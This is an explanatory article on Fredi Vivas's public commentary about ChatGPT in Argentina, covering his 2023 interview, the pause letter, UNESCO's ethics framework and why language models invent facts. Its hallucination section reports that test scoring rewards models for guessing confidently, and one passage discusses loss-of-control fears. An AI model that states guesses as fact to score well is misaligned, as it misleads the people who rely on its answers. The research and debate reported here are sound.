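# Fredi Vivas on ChatGPT and generative AI in the Argentine media

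## Who Fredi Vivas is and what ChatGPT brought to Argentina

Fredi Vivas is an Argentine systems engineer who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to the public in books, talks and the press. He runs RockingData, a data-science company he co-founded in 2017, and coordinates a programme in Big Data, the analysis of very large datasets, at the Universidad de San Andrés, a private university near Buenos Aires. His book on AI for general readers came out in 2021. When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Argentine newspapers, universities and event organisers turned to people who could explain it, including Vivas.

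Most published information about Vivas's career comes from people promoting an event or offering him for hire. The fullest account accompanied the announcement of a free talk in Posadas, the capital of the north-eastern province of Misiones, on 8 June 2023. According to Noticias del 6 (2023), Vivas studied computer systems engineering and then took postgraduate courses in AI, robotics, biotechnology, neuroscience and nanotechnology at Singularity University in Silicon Valley, where he represented Argentina in the Global Solutions Program. A brochure from the events agency Evenpro, *Ciclo Intensivo de IA*, repeats this nearly word for word and adds a teaching degree in industrial subjects and a second book, *Invisible*.

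The brochure also shows how such texts exaggerate. On its first page Evenpro bills him as a leading figure of "Singularity ( NASA)", and further on as an alumnus of "Singularity University (NASA + GOOGLE)". The biography underneath supports only the claim that the school was on a NASA site. In a 2023 interview he estimated that he had worked in the field for about twelve years, which would mean he started around 2011.

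Both promoters use identical wording to list the places where he has spoken or offered opinions: TEDx talks, the news agency Télam, the daily newspapers Clarín, La Nación and Perfil, the news sites Infobae and Filo News, the Buenos Aires city channel Canal de la Ciudad, "and others". Because the wording is the same, the second list does not confirm the first. Neither gives dates, programme titles or links. The list is broadly believable, because other newspapers have quoted him and covered his talks, but it does not show how often he appeared or what he said.

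The publisher Galerna released Vivas's *¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?* ("How do machines think?") in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT. Its blurb opens with a joke that an AI could have written the book and, in part, did. It then mentions machine-written essays alongside AI that forecasts how many flu patients will reach a hospital in a fortnight and AI that spots fraudulent card payments. Vivas was therefore writing about text generators before most of his readers could try one. A later book, *Generación IA*, is mainly about collaborating with such systems. The summary in *Novedades preventa*, from the bookseller Casa del Libro, describes AI as an ally that extends human abilities and not as a rival for people's jobs.

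### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The idea of predicting text is much older than the machines that made it useful. Felipe Bravo Márquez, in an article for Bits de Ciencia's *Inteligencia artificial generativa* (2023), an issue of the University of Chile's computing magazine, began its history with Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who in the mid-twentieth century measured how well people can guess the next letter of an English text.

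Training goes roughly as follows. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the run is *La capital de la Argentina es Buenos* and the next word in the training text is *Aires*. The penalty for that word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that gave *Aires* a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of about 0.11; one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. In symbols, the training looks for parameters θ that make the average penalty

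L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

as small as possible, where xₜ is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens.

Grammar and geography both help predict the next word, so training leaves traces of them in the model's parameters without anyone entering them by hand.

To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. It repeats this until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

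A model with only this training continues text rather than answering people. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. OpenAI therefore trained the model further, on sample conversations that people had written and on people's rankings of its answers, and added a chat window. The request that a user types into the window is the prompt. The program passes the model the prompt and the earlier part of the conversation, and the model continues that text to produce the reply. The wording of a prompt matters so much because it changes the text that the model continues.

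Press explanations of how ChatGPT works varied in accuracy. El Cronista's *ChatGPT sobre la Argentina de los años 90* correctly spelled out GPT as "Generative Pre-trained Transformer" (a transformer is the type of network) and explained that the network had been trained on large amounts of text. Less precisely, *ChatGPT* (2023), in the Chilean magazine Mensaje, said the program drafts answers "based on information contained in the web", and La Nación's editorial *Dilemas que provoca la inteligencia artificial* described language models as acting on gigantic databases. A reader could take either phrase to mean that ChatGPT looks its answers up. The November 2022 version had no connection to the web and no store of documents to consult, so it relied only on its parameters and the conversation. Its training had rewarded likely text, which can be false. A falsehood that a model presents as fact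 is usually called a hallucination.

### Generative and predictive AI

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, video or other content in response to a request. Vivas's company, RockingData, grew out of predictive AI, which uses past data to estimate a future outcome, such as demand for a product or the risk of fraud. El Cronista's *Qué hay que estudiar para ganarle al avance de la inteligencia artificial* describes RockingData as a firm that lets companies make predictions at scale. The promoters' biographies list the online marketplace Mercado Libre, the oil company YPF and the brewer AB InBev among its clients.

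*Machine o human learning*, another article in the same business daily, El Cronista, describes the steps from data to decision. The software analyses data about a case and produces a prediction, which the article treats as only a recommendation. Someone must then decide what to do with it, unless the organisation lets the software decide too. To detect card fraud, for example, a bank trains a model on past payments labelled honest or fraudulent, using details such as amount, place and time of day. The model then gives each new payment a score, such as a 97% chance of fraud. The bank still has to choose the score at which it blocks a card, and that choice depends on how many honest customers' cards it is willing to block by mistake.

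In the interview preserved as SDG Universities' *Fredi Vivas & the Fascination with Understanding How Machines "Think"*, Vivas described working with Diego Pereyra, who wrote a book on the future of health care, to predict COVID cases at the Güemes clinic. He thought the same approach would work for dengue or another disease. He argued that a forecast, perfect or not, is much better than having no idea what may happen. That is a reasonable standard for planning beds and shifts, but he gave no figures on the forecasts' accuracy, so readers cannot tell how much better than guesswork they were.

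The two kinds of AI are less distinct than their names suggest, since a language model also makes predictions, in its case of the next token. In practice, they differ in what an organisation has to do to use them. The clinic's model is useless without the clinic's records, in decent order, and someone who can turn a forecast into a staffing plan. ChatGPT is already trained, and an employee can open it in a browser without asking anyone. Organisations also have to check the results differently. The clinic can compare a forecast of forty patients with the real number two weeks later, but a generated report has no single right answer to compare it with, so a person has to read it.

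Vivas kept teaching predictive AI after generative AI had taken over the headlines. He shares the four blocks of Evenpro's course with Augusto Salvatto, an innovation consultant. Salvatto teaches generative AI and its everyday tools. Vivas covers the history of AI, the main algorithms and what a data project is, and runs an exercise in which participants define a problem, question their data, find patterns and reach a business decision. He has both first-hand knowledge of predictive AI and a commercial interest in it, which is relevant to his later complaint that organisations neglect it.

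Vivas told his interviewer that RockingData employs philosophers, who think about how to reduce bias in AI systems, and that it also needs people who know law, politics and psychology. There is no accompanying staff list to confirm this.

### ChatGPT reaches the Argentine public

By March 2023 Mensaje was reporting that ChatGPT had gained more than a hundred million registered users in two months, growing much faster than Facebook or Twitter had. Argentina encountered ChatGPT at the same time as everyone else, and its press responded in several ways. The El Cronista columnist who had explained the letters GPT also interviewed the program about the Argentine economy and the danger AI posed to people's jobs. La Nación covered the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its column *La inteligencia artificial y el futuro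 del empleo* briefly questioned whether anyone could monitor such a pause, with thousands of people working on the technology. The column then turned to employment and offered some comfort from history, because people displaced by new technology had found other occupations before.

Local outlets needed more basic explanations. In May 2023 El Cuco Digital, a news site in Mendoza, in western Argentina, observed that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "Chat GPT" had entered everyday vocabulary, bringing expectations, confusion and fear. For *Chat GPT* (2023), its staff asked a local engineer, Rodolfo Giro, what AI was and how it affected people's lives. Giro advised limits for children and adolescents and talked about the jobs that would disappear. Vivas filled the same role for larger audiences, who had much the same questions about what AI was, whether it was dangerous and what would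 happen to their jobs.

The state also wanted explanations. A team at the University of Buenos Aires led by Flavia Costa prepared a study with Argentina Futura, a programme of the national cabinet office. *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial* (Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) covers regulation, safety, the labour market and the views of trade unions, with the quality of Argentine democracy as its main concern, and includes a glossary. ChatGPT was probably not the only reason for the study. Interviews and a team of eleven, including Costa, take time to organise, and officials may have wanted such a study before the chatbot made the subject fashionable.

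Vivas had an advantage in this market because he had published his book in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Other popular books followed the release, among them *Artificial*, which the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman and the entrepreneur Santiago Bilinkis wrote as a conversation about the origins, uses and risks of AI. Vivas's talk in Posadas bore his book's name, and the organisers, a group called Silicon Misiones, promised an account of AI's limits, its risks and the jobs of the future. The people who introduced his 2023 interview said that ChatGPT was still the compulsory topic and that the questions in his book were back with more urgency than ever. None of this measures demand, since promoters have an interest in calling their subject urgent. But a free talk in a theatre in Posadas, an interview at an education company and an engineer's advice column in Mendoza, all within a few months,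 suggest that there was demand.

### What survives of his commentary

A reader who wants to know what Vivas said about ChatGPT has a small set of texts to go on:

- The 2023 interview, which the education company Ticmas and the Universidad de San Andrés arranged, is the longest. The copy on the SDG Universities site is partly in Spanish and partly in what looks like machine English, and one answer, on the pause letter, runs together without punctuation. The drift is clear throughout, but the English wording is often not his.
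- Slides remain from a talk of September 2023 in Olavarría, in Buenos Aires province, for CREA, a network of farmers' groups. In Vivas (2023), in *Humanos en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, works by people stand beside works by machines. Slides preserve what the audience saw and very little of what he told them.
- An article of 2024 deals with how fast generative AI would spread in Latin America.
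- In June 2026 the Mendoza daily Los Andes followed his appearance at a business event on AI, with an interview by Laciar, in *Fredi Vivas, a fondo*, and a report by Chiani, in *Fredi Vivas en Ciclo Pilares*.
- El Cronista has quoted him briefly and without a clear date, once on jobs and once, in El Cronista's *Los tres desafíos que enfrentan las empresas*, on what holds companies back.

No transcript or dated written summary of any television, radio or podcast appearance by Vivas has been found, although recordings may well exist. The promoters' list does not separate broadcasts from newspaper quotations, or appearances before ChatGPT from those after it. The written record probably lacks his shortest answers to the simplest questions, since a broadcast guest in early 2023 would have had the least time to respond. Most people in Argentina would have heard those answers.

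## The 2023 interview: how he explained ChatGPT and its dangers

Vivas gave the interview in the Ticmas auditorium. The copy on SDGs Universities has no date, but he and his interviewer discuss the pause letter, so the interview took place in late March 2023 or later. What Vivas said about ChatGPT's users, owners and training data is available only in machine-translated English. His answers about cost, thinking machines, the letter and UNESCO are in Spanish and presumably close to what he said.

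### Users, data and money

The interviewer began by asking whether AI would still be science fiction without ChatGPT. Vivas said maybe, although companies had been using AI for fifteen or twenty years. He said the change was in access, and cited ChatGPT's million users in five days as evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that figure on 5 December 2022, five days after the release. It counts sign-ups, so it is better evidence that people were curious about ChatGPT than that they found it useful.

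Vivas exaggerated when he added that the public had never before been able to use and interact with an AI tool. Later in the same interview, he said the world is full of AI "robots", such as those that recommend films or guide drivers home on Waze. ChatGPT was new because it let people type almost any request and get a fluent answer.

Vivas's account of who ran OpenAI is wrong. In the English version, he says Elon Musk and Microsoft headed the company when it created ChatGPT, and that Musk left afterwards. CONECTA, the news site of the Mexican university Tecnológico de Monterrey, says Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and left in 2018. Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI began in 2019. The interviewer's question had already linked the project to Musk and Microsoft, and Vivas may have gone along with it.

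He said ChatGPT's advantage over everything else was the amount of data behind it, which he described as all of Wikipedia, 17 billion web pages and all the programming blogs in the world, as if it had read everything humanity has digitised. OpenAI never published a full list of the training data for the first ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the closest substitute, a list for the earlier model GPT-3, and that data falls well short of everything humanity has digitised. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering, about an eightieth. It added a second collection of web text, two sets of books and the English-language Wikipedia. It stopped training after 300 billion tokens, when the model had gone through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

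Nothing in the list matches 17 billion pages. The filtered Common Crawl text would average about 24 tokens a page over that many pages, or roughly one sentence. The unfiltered 45 terabytes would average about 2.6 kilobytes a page, which is believable, so the 17 billion figure may describe a raw crawl. Raw crawls do reach such sizes, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a later public dataset of 100 billion documents from Common Crawl.

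For a Spanish-speaking audience, the error about Wikipedia matters more. According to the same survey, developers commonly used only the English edition, including for GPT-3 and for LaMDA, the Google model behind Bard. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) provides a further hint by examining tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A developer builds a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reveals what the sample contained. For GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, the paper estimated that the sample was 62.6% code and 0.6% Spanish. The 0.6% is only suggestive, because the model's training text may have had a different mix. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the estimate for Spanish was 2.8%.

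GPT-3's advantage came from its size as well as the quantity of text it trained on. Its developers deliberately trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical, and the largest had 175 billion parameters. A model also doesn't retain everything it trains on, so the phrase "as if it had read everything" leads people to expect a better memory than it has. Without any worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA, but only 14.6% of those in Natural Questions, which come from real Google searches.

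On money Vivas was more reliable. Anyone can develop an AI at home with Python, a free programming language, he said, and the expensive part is the training. His research team had told him that they could have made a GPT model too, and he wondered what it would have cost. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token, which for GPT-3 gives

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

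OpenAI used V100 graphics chips. At a sustained 30 trillion operations a second, training would take one chip more than three centuries and a thousand chips about four months. The researchers used part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, which fits Vivas's explanation that the companies formed their alliance because OpenAI needed a cloud and Microsoft had one, Azure. When the researchers discovered that a bug had left some test material in the training data, they kept the model as it was because retraining would have cost too much.

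Vivas also said, without naming anyone, that he knew people in Argentina who were making ChatGPT-style systems that worked well. This fits with his point about cost if they were adapting a model someone else had trained, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch.

The interviewer asked whether ChatGPT should have come from Google. Vivas replied that Google had invented the Transformer in 2017, had digital data going back to 1998 and would use Bard to compete strongly. He also said that Bard ran on LaMDA, and reminded the interviewer that an engineer had said this model was alive. He was right about the Transformer's date and about the model behind Bard.

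### Whether machines think

The interviewer cited the engineer's claim, the historian Yuval Harari's warnings and the pause letter, and asked how dangerous AI was. Vivas answered that any non-human intelligence arouses suspicion, perhaps because we believe that only humans can be intelligent. He said AI cannot feel emotions or have anything like a consciousness, although we do not really know what consciousness is. People say "learning" and "thinking" for simplicity, he explained, but these are human concepts and machines do neither. He said machines do something similar, in that they "understand the environment" in order to simulate a type of intelligence.

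Vivas had written a book called *How do machines think?*, whose cover shows a robot in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*. His reply to the engineer is reasonable. A model trained on human writing will produce fluent sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any, so the sentences are poor evidence. But if nobody knows what consciousness is, Vivas cannot rule it out completely. He could have said that there was no good reason to believe the model was conscious.

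His claim that the system does not learn is harder to defend. In computer science, a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience, and by that definition a language model learns as its predictions get better in training. GPT-3 also improved within a single prompt. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, it scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% when the prompt contained several solved ones, with no change to its parameters. (A single example made it slightly worse.) Some of this gain came from the examples making clear that the answer was exactly one word. Still, if a person improved this way, we would say they had learned the task quickly.

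Pereira (2025) takes a similar view to Vivas in *La Antropomorfización de las Máquinas*, an article in an Argentine academic journal. Pereira argues that the term "machine learning" encourages people to wrongly equate it with human learning, because they hear "learning" and ignore the limiting word "machine", and that people can learn from a few events while machines need enormous amounts of data. The word "learning" causes practical mistakes. Someone who corrects ChatGPT may assume that it has permanently learned the correction, as a colleague would, but the correction stays in that conversation and the model's parameters don't change. OpenAI later added a memory feature that carries some information from one chat to the next, which makes this mistake even easier to make.

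The American philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down. A simulated addition, however, produces the actual sum, and intelligence looks more like addition, at least in its results. If a program finds the error in a contract, the client has no reason to care whether the program was thinking. This is the best reply to Vivas's point about simulation, and it does not require machines to feel anything. Pereira accepts much of it, holding that machines do not think but can still outdo people at complex problems by other methods.

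Vivas took on a large dispute by saying that the machine simulates *intelligence*, and he relied on another human word, "understand", to explain it. He might answer that he was only trying to calm people who imagined something alive inside the computer, but a narrower claim would have been enough for that. In El Litoral, a newspaper in Santa Fe, the AI researcher Leandro Di Persia said that GPT "simulates being a person". Nobody disputes that, since ChatGPT writes like a person and is not one. The thinker Miguel Benasayag goes further than either of them. *Asistimos a una delegación masiva de funciones del cerebro a las máquinas* (Liaudat, 2024), an interview with Benasayag, mentions his book *La inteligencia artificial no piensa (el cerebro tampoco)*, "Artificial intelligence does not think (neither does the brain)". If brains do not think either, then a machine's inability to think cannot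 be what separates it from a brain.

So the simulation argument is weak evidence against machines having feelings, and it doesn't show any limit on what they can do. This is a problem for his answer, because the interviewer had asked about danger.

### The pause letter

Vivas gave two explanations for the letter. One was that Musk wanted to freeze large language models, including GPT, because we do not yet understand their effect on society, jobs and legislation. The other was that Musk was starting a competitor and wanted to hold the others back. The transcript is garbled at this point, but Vivas clearly says "Elon Musk's letter".

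Musk signed the open letter, but it came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

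There were grounds for the suspicion about Musk. He had registered an AI company, X.AI, that same March, and had given the Future of Life Institute ten million dollars in 2015. The Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana also found it "at least curious" that a technology pioneer should ask for a pause. But even if Musk had an ulterior motive, it would not explain why Bengio, the founder of the Quebec research institute Mila, signed the letter, or why more than 1,500 professors did so in its first days, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Nor would it show whether the letter was right.

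The letter's demand was narrower than Vivas suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for a six-month pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories will not stop voluntarily. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed available. Vivas later remarked that Musk could hardly stop AI while Tesla was using it in cars, but the letter expressly exempted AI development in general.

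He also left out the letter's most alarming reason. The signatories worry about propaganda and jobs, which he more or less covered, but they also ask whether we should develop non-human minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". La Mañana reported this fear in one sentence. Whether or not the fear is convincing, the assurance that AI is only a simulation does not answer it, because a system can be hard to control without having emotions. It only needs to be capable and to pursue something its makers did not intend. Vivas did not discuss that possibility in the text that survives.

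No laboratory stopped because of the letter. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatures and called for laws. Two years later the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public is strongly in favour.

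### Compulsory training and the UNESCO framework

Vivas then turned from the letter to the American legislators who questioned Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of users. He said you could tell they did not understand what they were asking. The interviewer thought the same had happened with TikTok, and Vivas expected it to continue. He concluded that AI training should be compulsory for legislators and for society in general.

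The hearings support the first half of his argument. Some senators struggled with the basics of Facebook's business, and it is easy to evade questions from a legislator who cannot follow the answers. Compulsory training for everyone is a far bigger proposal, and Vivas did not say who would teach it, what it would contain or what would happen to people who refused. He also earns part of his living by teaching such courses, which does not make him wrong but does give him a financial interest in the proposal.

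He ended the interview by saying that learning about something helps you lose your fear of it. That is often true of people who imagine a Terminator, but Bengio and Russell know as much about AI as almost anyone, and they helped with the letter because they were worried.

Vivas said that little had been written on responsible development. According to him, the only thing available was a *tratado*, a framework that UNESCO had made a year earlier after studying good practice in 150 countries for two years. He meant UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the member states adopted on 23 November 2021. *Tratado* can mean either "treaty" or "treatise". If he meant a treaty, he was mistaken, because the text is non-binding, as Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* noted, and that is partly why all 193 members could agree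 to it.

His figure of two years is correct, and his figure of 150 countries probably comes from the consultation, which involved experts from 155 countries according to UNESCO (2020). The consultation did not study how those countries used AI. A group of 24 experts wrote a first version between March and May 2020, working online because of the pandemic. UNESCO then collected comments through a public survey, regional meetings and workshops, and the experts revised the text. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the number of comments at more than 50,000.

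That draft also disproves the claim that nothing else existed. Its preamble cites guidance that Argentine developers could already read in 2019, including the AI recommendation of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the principles of the G20 (which includes Argentina), the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, and several private and academic declarations.

Vivas better explained why such documents are useful. Before them, he said, people starting an AI project had to imagine for themselves what might go wrong. His example was a bank app that transfers money by voice and might not understand a customer who is elderly or dyslexic. Dyslexia mainly affects reading, so a speech impairment would have been a better example. UNESCO's draft gives developers a procedure for anticipating such problems, an ethical impact assessment that covers a system from design to disposal.

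Vivas discussed the letter and the framework a few minutes apart without connecting them, although UNESCO already had. On 30 March 2023 its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, responded to the letter by urging governments to implement the Recommendation (Ghana News Agency, *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*). Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, told UN News (2024) that the text had helped the government think critically about AI and its regulation, that a bill was nearly ready for Congress, and that officials were also considering how to train people. Vivas had also called for training but said little about legislation.

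### His forecasts, seen from 2026

Vivas expected Bard to be a great competitor to ChatGPT, although by his own account many people thought that nobody could catch OpenAI. He was right about Google, whose Bard, renamed Gemini in February 2024, is now one of ChatGPT's main rivals. It is less clear whether Google's data from 1998 onwards had much to do with this, as he supposed.

Vivas made his second forecast when the interviewer suggested that prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests, might become more important than programming. He doubted it. He said people would soon stop writing prompts and would ask Alexa or Siri aloud for a text in the style of Borges, though he no longer knew whether that would take years, months or weeks. His forecast about speech was good. ChatGPT now accepts speech and images as well as text, according to LIMSWiki, a reference wiki. But people still type,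 and a spoken request is still a prompt, because the speaker has to decide how long the text should be and what it should be about.

Finally, he imagined that ChatGPT itself would disappear and become part of other things, such as email. There were already public signs of this in March 2023, when Google announced writing help for Gmail and Microsoft announced an assistant for Outlook and Word built on OpenAI's models. Both companies released these features, but ChatGPT remains a product that people open by name. Some integration has also gone the other way, since OpenAI began letting other companies' services plug into ChatGPT that same month.

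## Invented facts and synthetic content: the 2023 talk and the question of trust

Vivas opened his September 2023 talk to the CREA farmers' groups in Olavarría with what looks like a guessing game. His slides show a cat, then label it "artificial" and name the site that made it, This Cat Does Not Exist. An 1887 painting by the Russian artist Ivan Kramskoy, labelled human, is followed by a picture from the image generator Midjourney. The slides also include lines by the Venezuelan poet Rafael Cadenas, beginning *Enséñame, rehazme a fondo* ("Teach me, remake me thoroughly"), and a poem by Rytr, a commercial writing program, that asks a string of questions about how to find love. The sequence ends with faces, two labelled artificial and one human. Each poem first appears without its label, so the farmers probably had a moment to guess, but the slides do not record what Vivas said.

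### What the demonstration can show

The slides are good evidence that machines could already produce synthetic content that a person might take for human work, since one convincing example is enough to prove it. Artificial faces like these were not new. Canal Once's *Deepfakes (video de información ficticia)* (2020), a notice from the Mexican public broadcaster, had mentioned This Person Does Not Exist, the site behind the faces, almost three years before ChatGPT. The notice listed the site alongside deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos that show people doing things they never did.

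The pictures on such sites come from two neural networks that compete in training, not from a language model. One turns random numbers into a picture, and the other estimates which pictures in a mixed set are generated and which are photographs. Whenever the second network correctly identifies a generated picture, an algorithm adjusts the first so that its next picture is harder to identify. This training favors pictures that the second network mistakes for photographs, so it is not surprising that people mistake them for photographs too.

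The slides cannot show how often people are deceived in practice. A speaker picks the best fakes, and a random guess between two labels is right half the time. The audience also knows that it is playing a game. The history part of the talk includes the question Alan Turing raised in 1950 of how to tell a machine from a human being. Turing's own test was harder to pass because the judge could question both candidates, which an audience looking at slides cannot do.

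How often people are right to suspect a face also depends on the proportion of fakes. Suppose that people spot 80% of artificial faces and wrongly suspect 10% of real ones. If half the faces on a screen are artificial, about 89% of the faces they suspect are fake. If one in a hundred is artificial, as might be true of a photo feed, the figure drops to about 7%, and nearly all the faces they suspect are real. A lecture that taught people to distrust every face could therefore do some harm, although there is no sign that Vivas meant to teach that.

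Knowing who or what made something also does not settle whether it is true. The timeline on the slides, in an ordinary human error, lists the chess computer Deep Blue as defeating Garry Kasparov in 1996. Deep Blue won a game that year but lost the match, and did not win a match against him until 1997. An artificial face deceives people only when someone passes it off as a real person, which an honest label prevents. A label helps much less with a wrong answer from ChatGPT, because the user already knows that a machine wrote it.

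The slides barely cover this second problem. One lists seven things ChatGPT can do, including summarising information and answering questions, but doesn't mention errors. Another describes a system that recognises twelve diseases or pests in images and gives its accuracy as 92.39%. Vivas may have added a warning aloud, but the slides gave the farmers an accuracy figure only for this predictive tool, not for ChatGPT, which they could try that evening.

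### Why a language model invents facts

No statement by Vivas on hallucinations, deepfakes or false news has been found. In the Argentine newspaper El Cronista (2023), Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, defined a hallucination as a grammatically perfect output with logical or factual errors that sometimes only a specialist can detect. Mariano Maisterrena, a speaker on AI, advised readers to check exact dates, bibliographies and names in particular.

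A made-up case shows why those are the risky items. Someone asks a chatbot for the first book of an obscure poet, whom the training text mentions two or three times without naming the book. The model has no entry for the poet that could turn out to be empty. It has parameters that reflect what first books by such poets tend to be called. After the words "her first book was", training text nearly always continues with a title and hardly ever with an admission of ignorance, so the probability goes to titles. Say that three plausible ones get 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. (A title is really several tokens long, but the principle is the same.)

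The program then picks one title. Any of them would read equally well, because grammar and tone are easy to predict even when the fact is not. The user sees a confidently worded sentence without the 0.40 probability behind it. If these probabilities accurately reflect the model's chances of being right, even the most likely title is wrong 60% of the time.

The invented title then becomes part of the text the model continues, so asking for more detail may produce a year, a publisher and a summary of the themes, all consistent with a book that does not exist. People tend to take detail as a sign of knowledge, but here it only follows from the first guess.

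Asking again in a new conversation is a cheap check. Two independent picks from these three titles agree with probability

0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345,

or about one time in three. For Borges's first book of poems, *Fervor de Buenos Aires*, the model might give the right title a probability of 0.98, and two answers would agree about 96% of the time. Disagreement is thus a useful warning. Agreement proves less, since a mistake that is common in the training text will come back every time.

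Language models invent facts because they produce likely sentences, and likely sentences can be false, most often on subjects with little training text. Istmo (2025), a Mexican magazine, went further and argued that models cannot be lying because they have no concept of truth, but the explanation does not depend on that claim.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made that last observation precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They argued that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model with only basic training should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Learning more grammar or general knowledge does not help, because nothing else in the text implies the date.

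That explains why a model lacks the fact, but not why it still doesn't answer "I don't know" after the further training that turns it into an assistant. The paper attributes this to the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the example, naming the most likely title earns 0.40 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A developer who wants a high score will therefore end up with a model that guesses, much as a student answers every multiple-choice question when wrong answers lose no points.

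The remedy the paper proposes is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, the guess at the poet's book is worth 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and it pays to say "I don't know".

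OpenAI, where three of the paper's four researchers worked, published an example of how misleading the usual scoring can be. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini, with 24% of answers correct against 22%. But the older model declined to answer just 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Anyone who had to act on the answers would much prefer the newer model. Guessing is therefore partly a choice that developers can change, though a model that declines half the questions may lose users to one that never does.

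Developers can also supply the model with relevant text. El Cronista, in an article on Argentine companies' use of AI, described how the lender Credicuotas does this with retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant passages in the company's manuals, rules and databases and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In the poet example, a library catalogue would raise the probability of the right title from 0.40 to nearly 1. Retrieval does not eliminate hallucinations, though the article says it does. The search may miss the right passage or return an old version of it, and the model may still misinterpret what it gets.

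In November 2026 the Spanish technology site Xataka treated AI hallucinations as a thing of the past. *¿Os acordáis de las "alucinaciones"?* ("Do you remember 'hallucinations'?"; Mohorte, 2026) dates the large number of inventions to the years up to about 2025. Models have improved a great deal, and the article is right about the trend. But two months earlier, *Se equivocó la IA* (2026), an opinion column in Argentina's Perfil, was about an invented book and an invented scientist. The columnist complained that search engines were no longer enough to catch such errors, and feared "one AI learning from the errors of another".

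If someone publishes the poet's invented title on a web page, a search tool may find it, or a later model may train on it, and the title then has a source. In 2023 Ditzend told El Cronista's readers that they could be certain search engine results had a basis in reality. That already overstated the web's reliability, and it becomes less true as people publish more chatbot text without checking it.

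### Trust as "the term of the year"

Vivas came closest to the subject when discussing what stops organisations from adopting AI. El Cronista quoted him in an undated article, apparently from 2026. He listed security and trust last, after two more technical obstacles, and said he thought of trust as the term of the year. The next printed sentence is *Vamos a poder confiar en los resultados que arroja la propia IA*, "We are going to be able to trust the results that AI itself produces".

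Read literally, that is a promise, which is odd at the end of a list of obstacles. Vivas more likely meant that companies were asking *whether* they could rely on the results. In spoken Spanish, a question can differ from a statement only in intonation, so the journalist may well have left out the question marks. The question is sensible, but in the quotation Vivas does not mention an error rate, a kind of task or a way of checking the results.

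In the El Cronista article that describes Credicuotas, he worried about the opposite mistake. He said superficial use and inflated expectations could lead to disappointment and to distrust of what AI can really do, including machine learning and deeper work with data. A manager who asks a chatbot for obscure facts and is misled by the answers may conclude that AI is useless, and then also turn down a forecasting model that has been right for years. The same article cites a 2025 survey in which 71% of Argentine workers who used AI at work used it only to look for information. Invented facts do the most damage in that use, unless the tool shows its sources and someone opens them.

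Trust should therefore depend on the task and on how hard the answer is to check. A user can judge ten suggested headlines at a glance, but has to check the date a law came into force against another source, which takes up part of the time saved.

### Evidence from newsrooms

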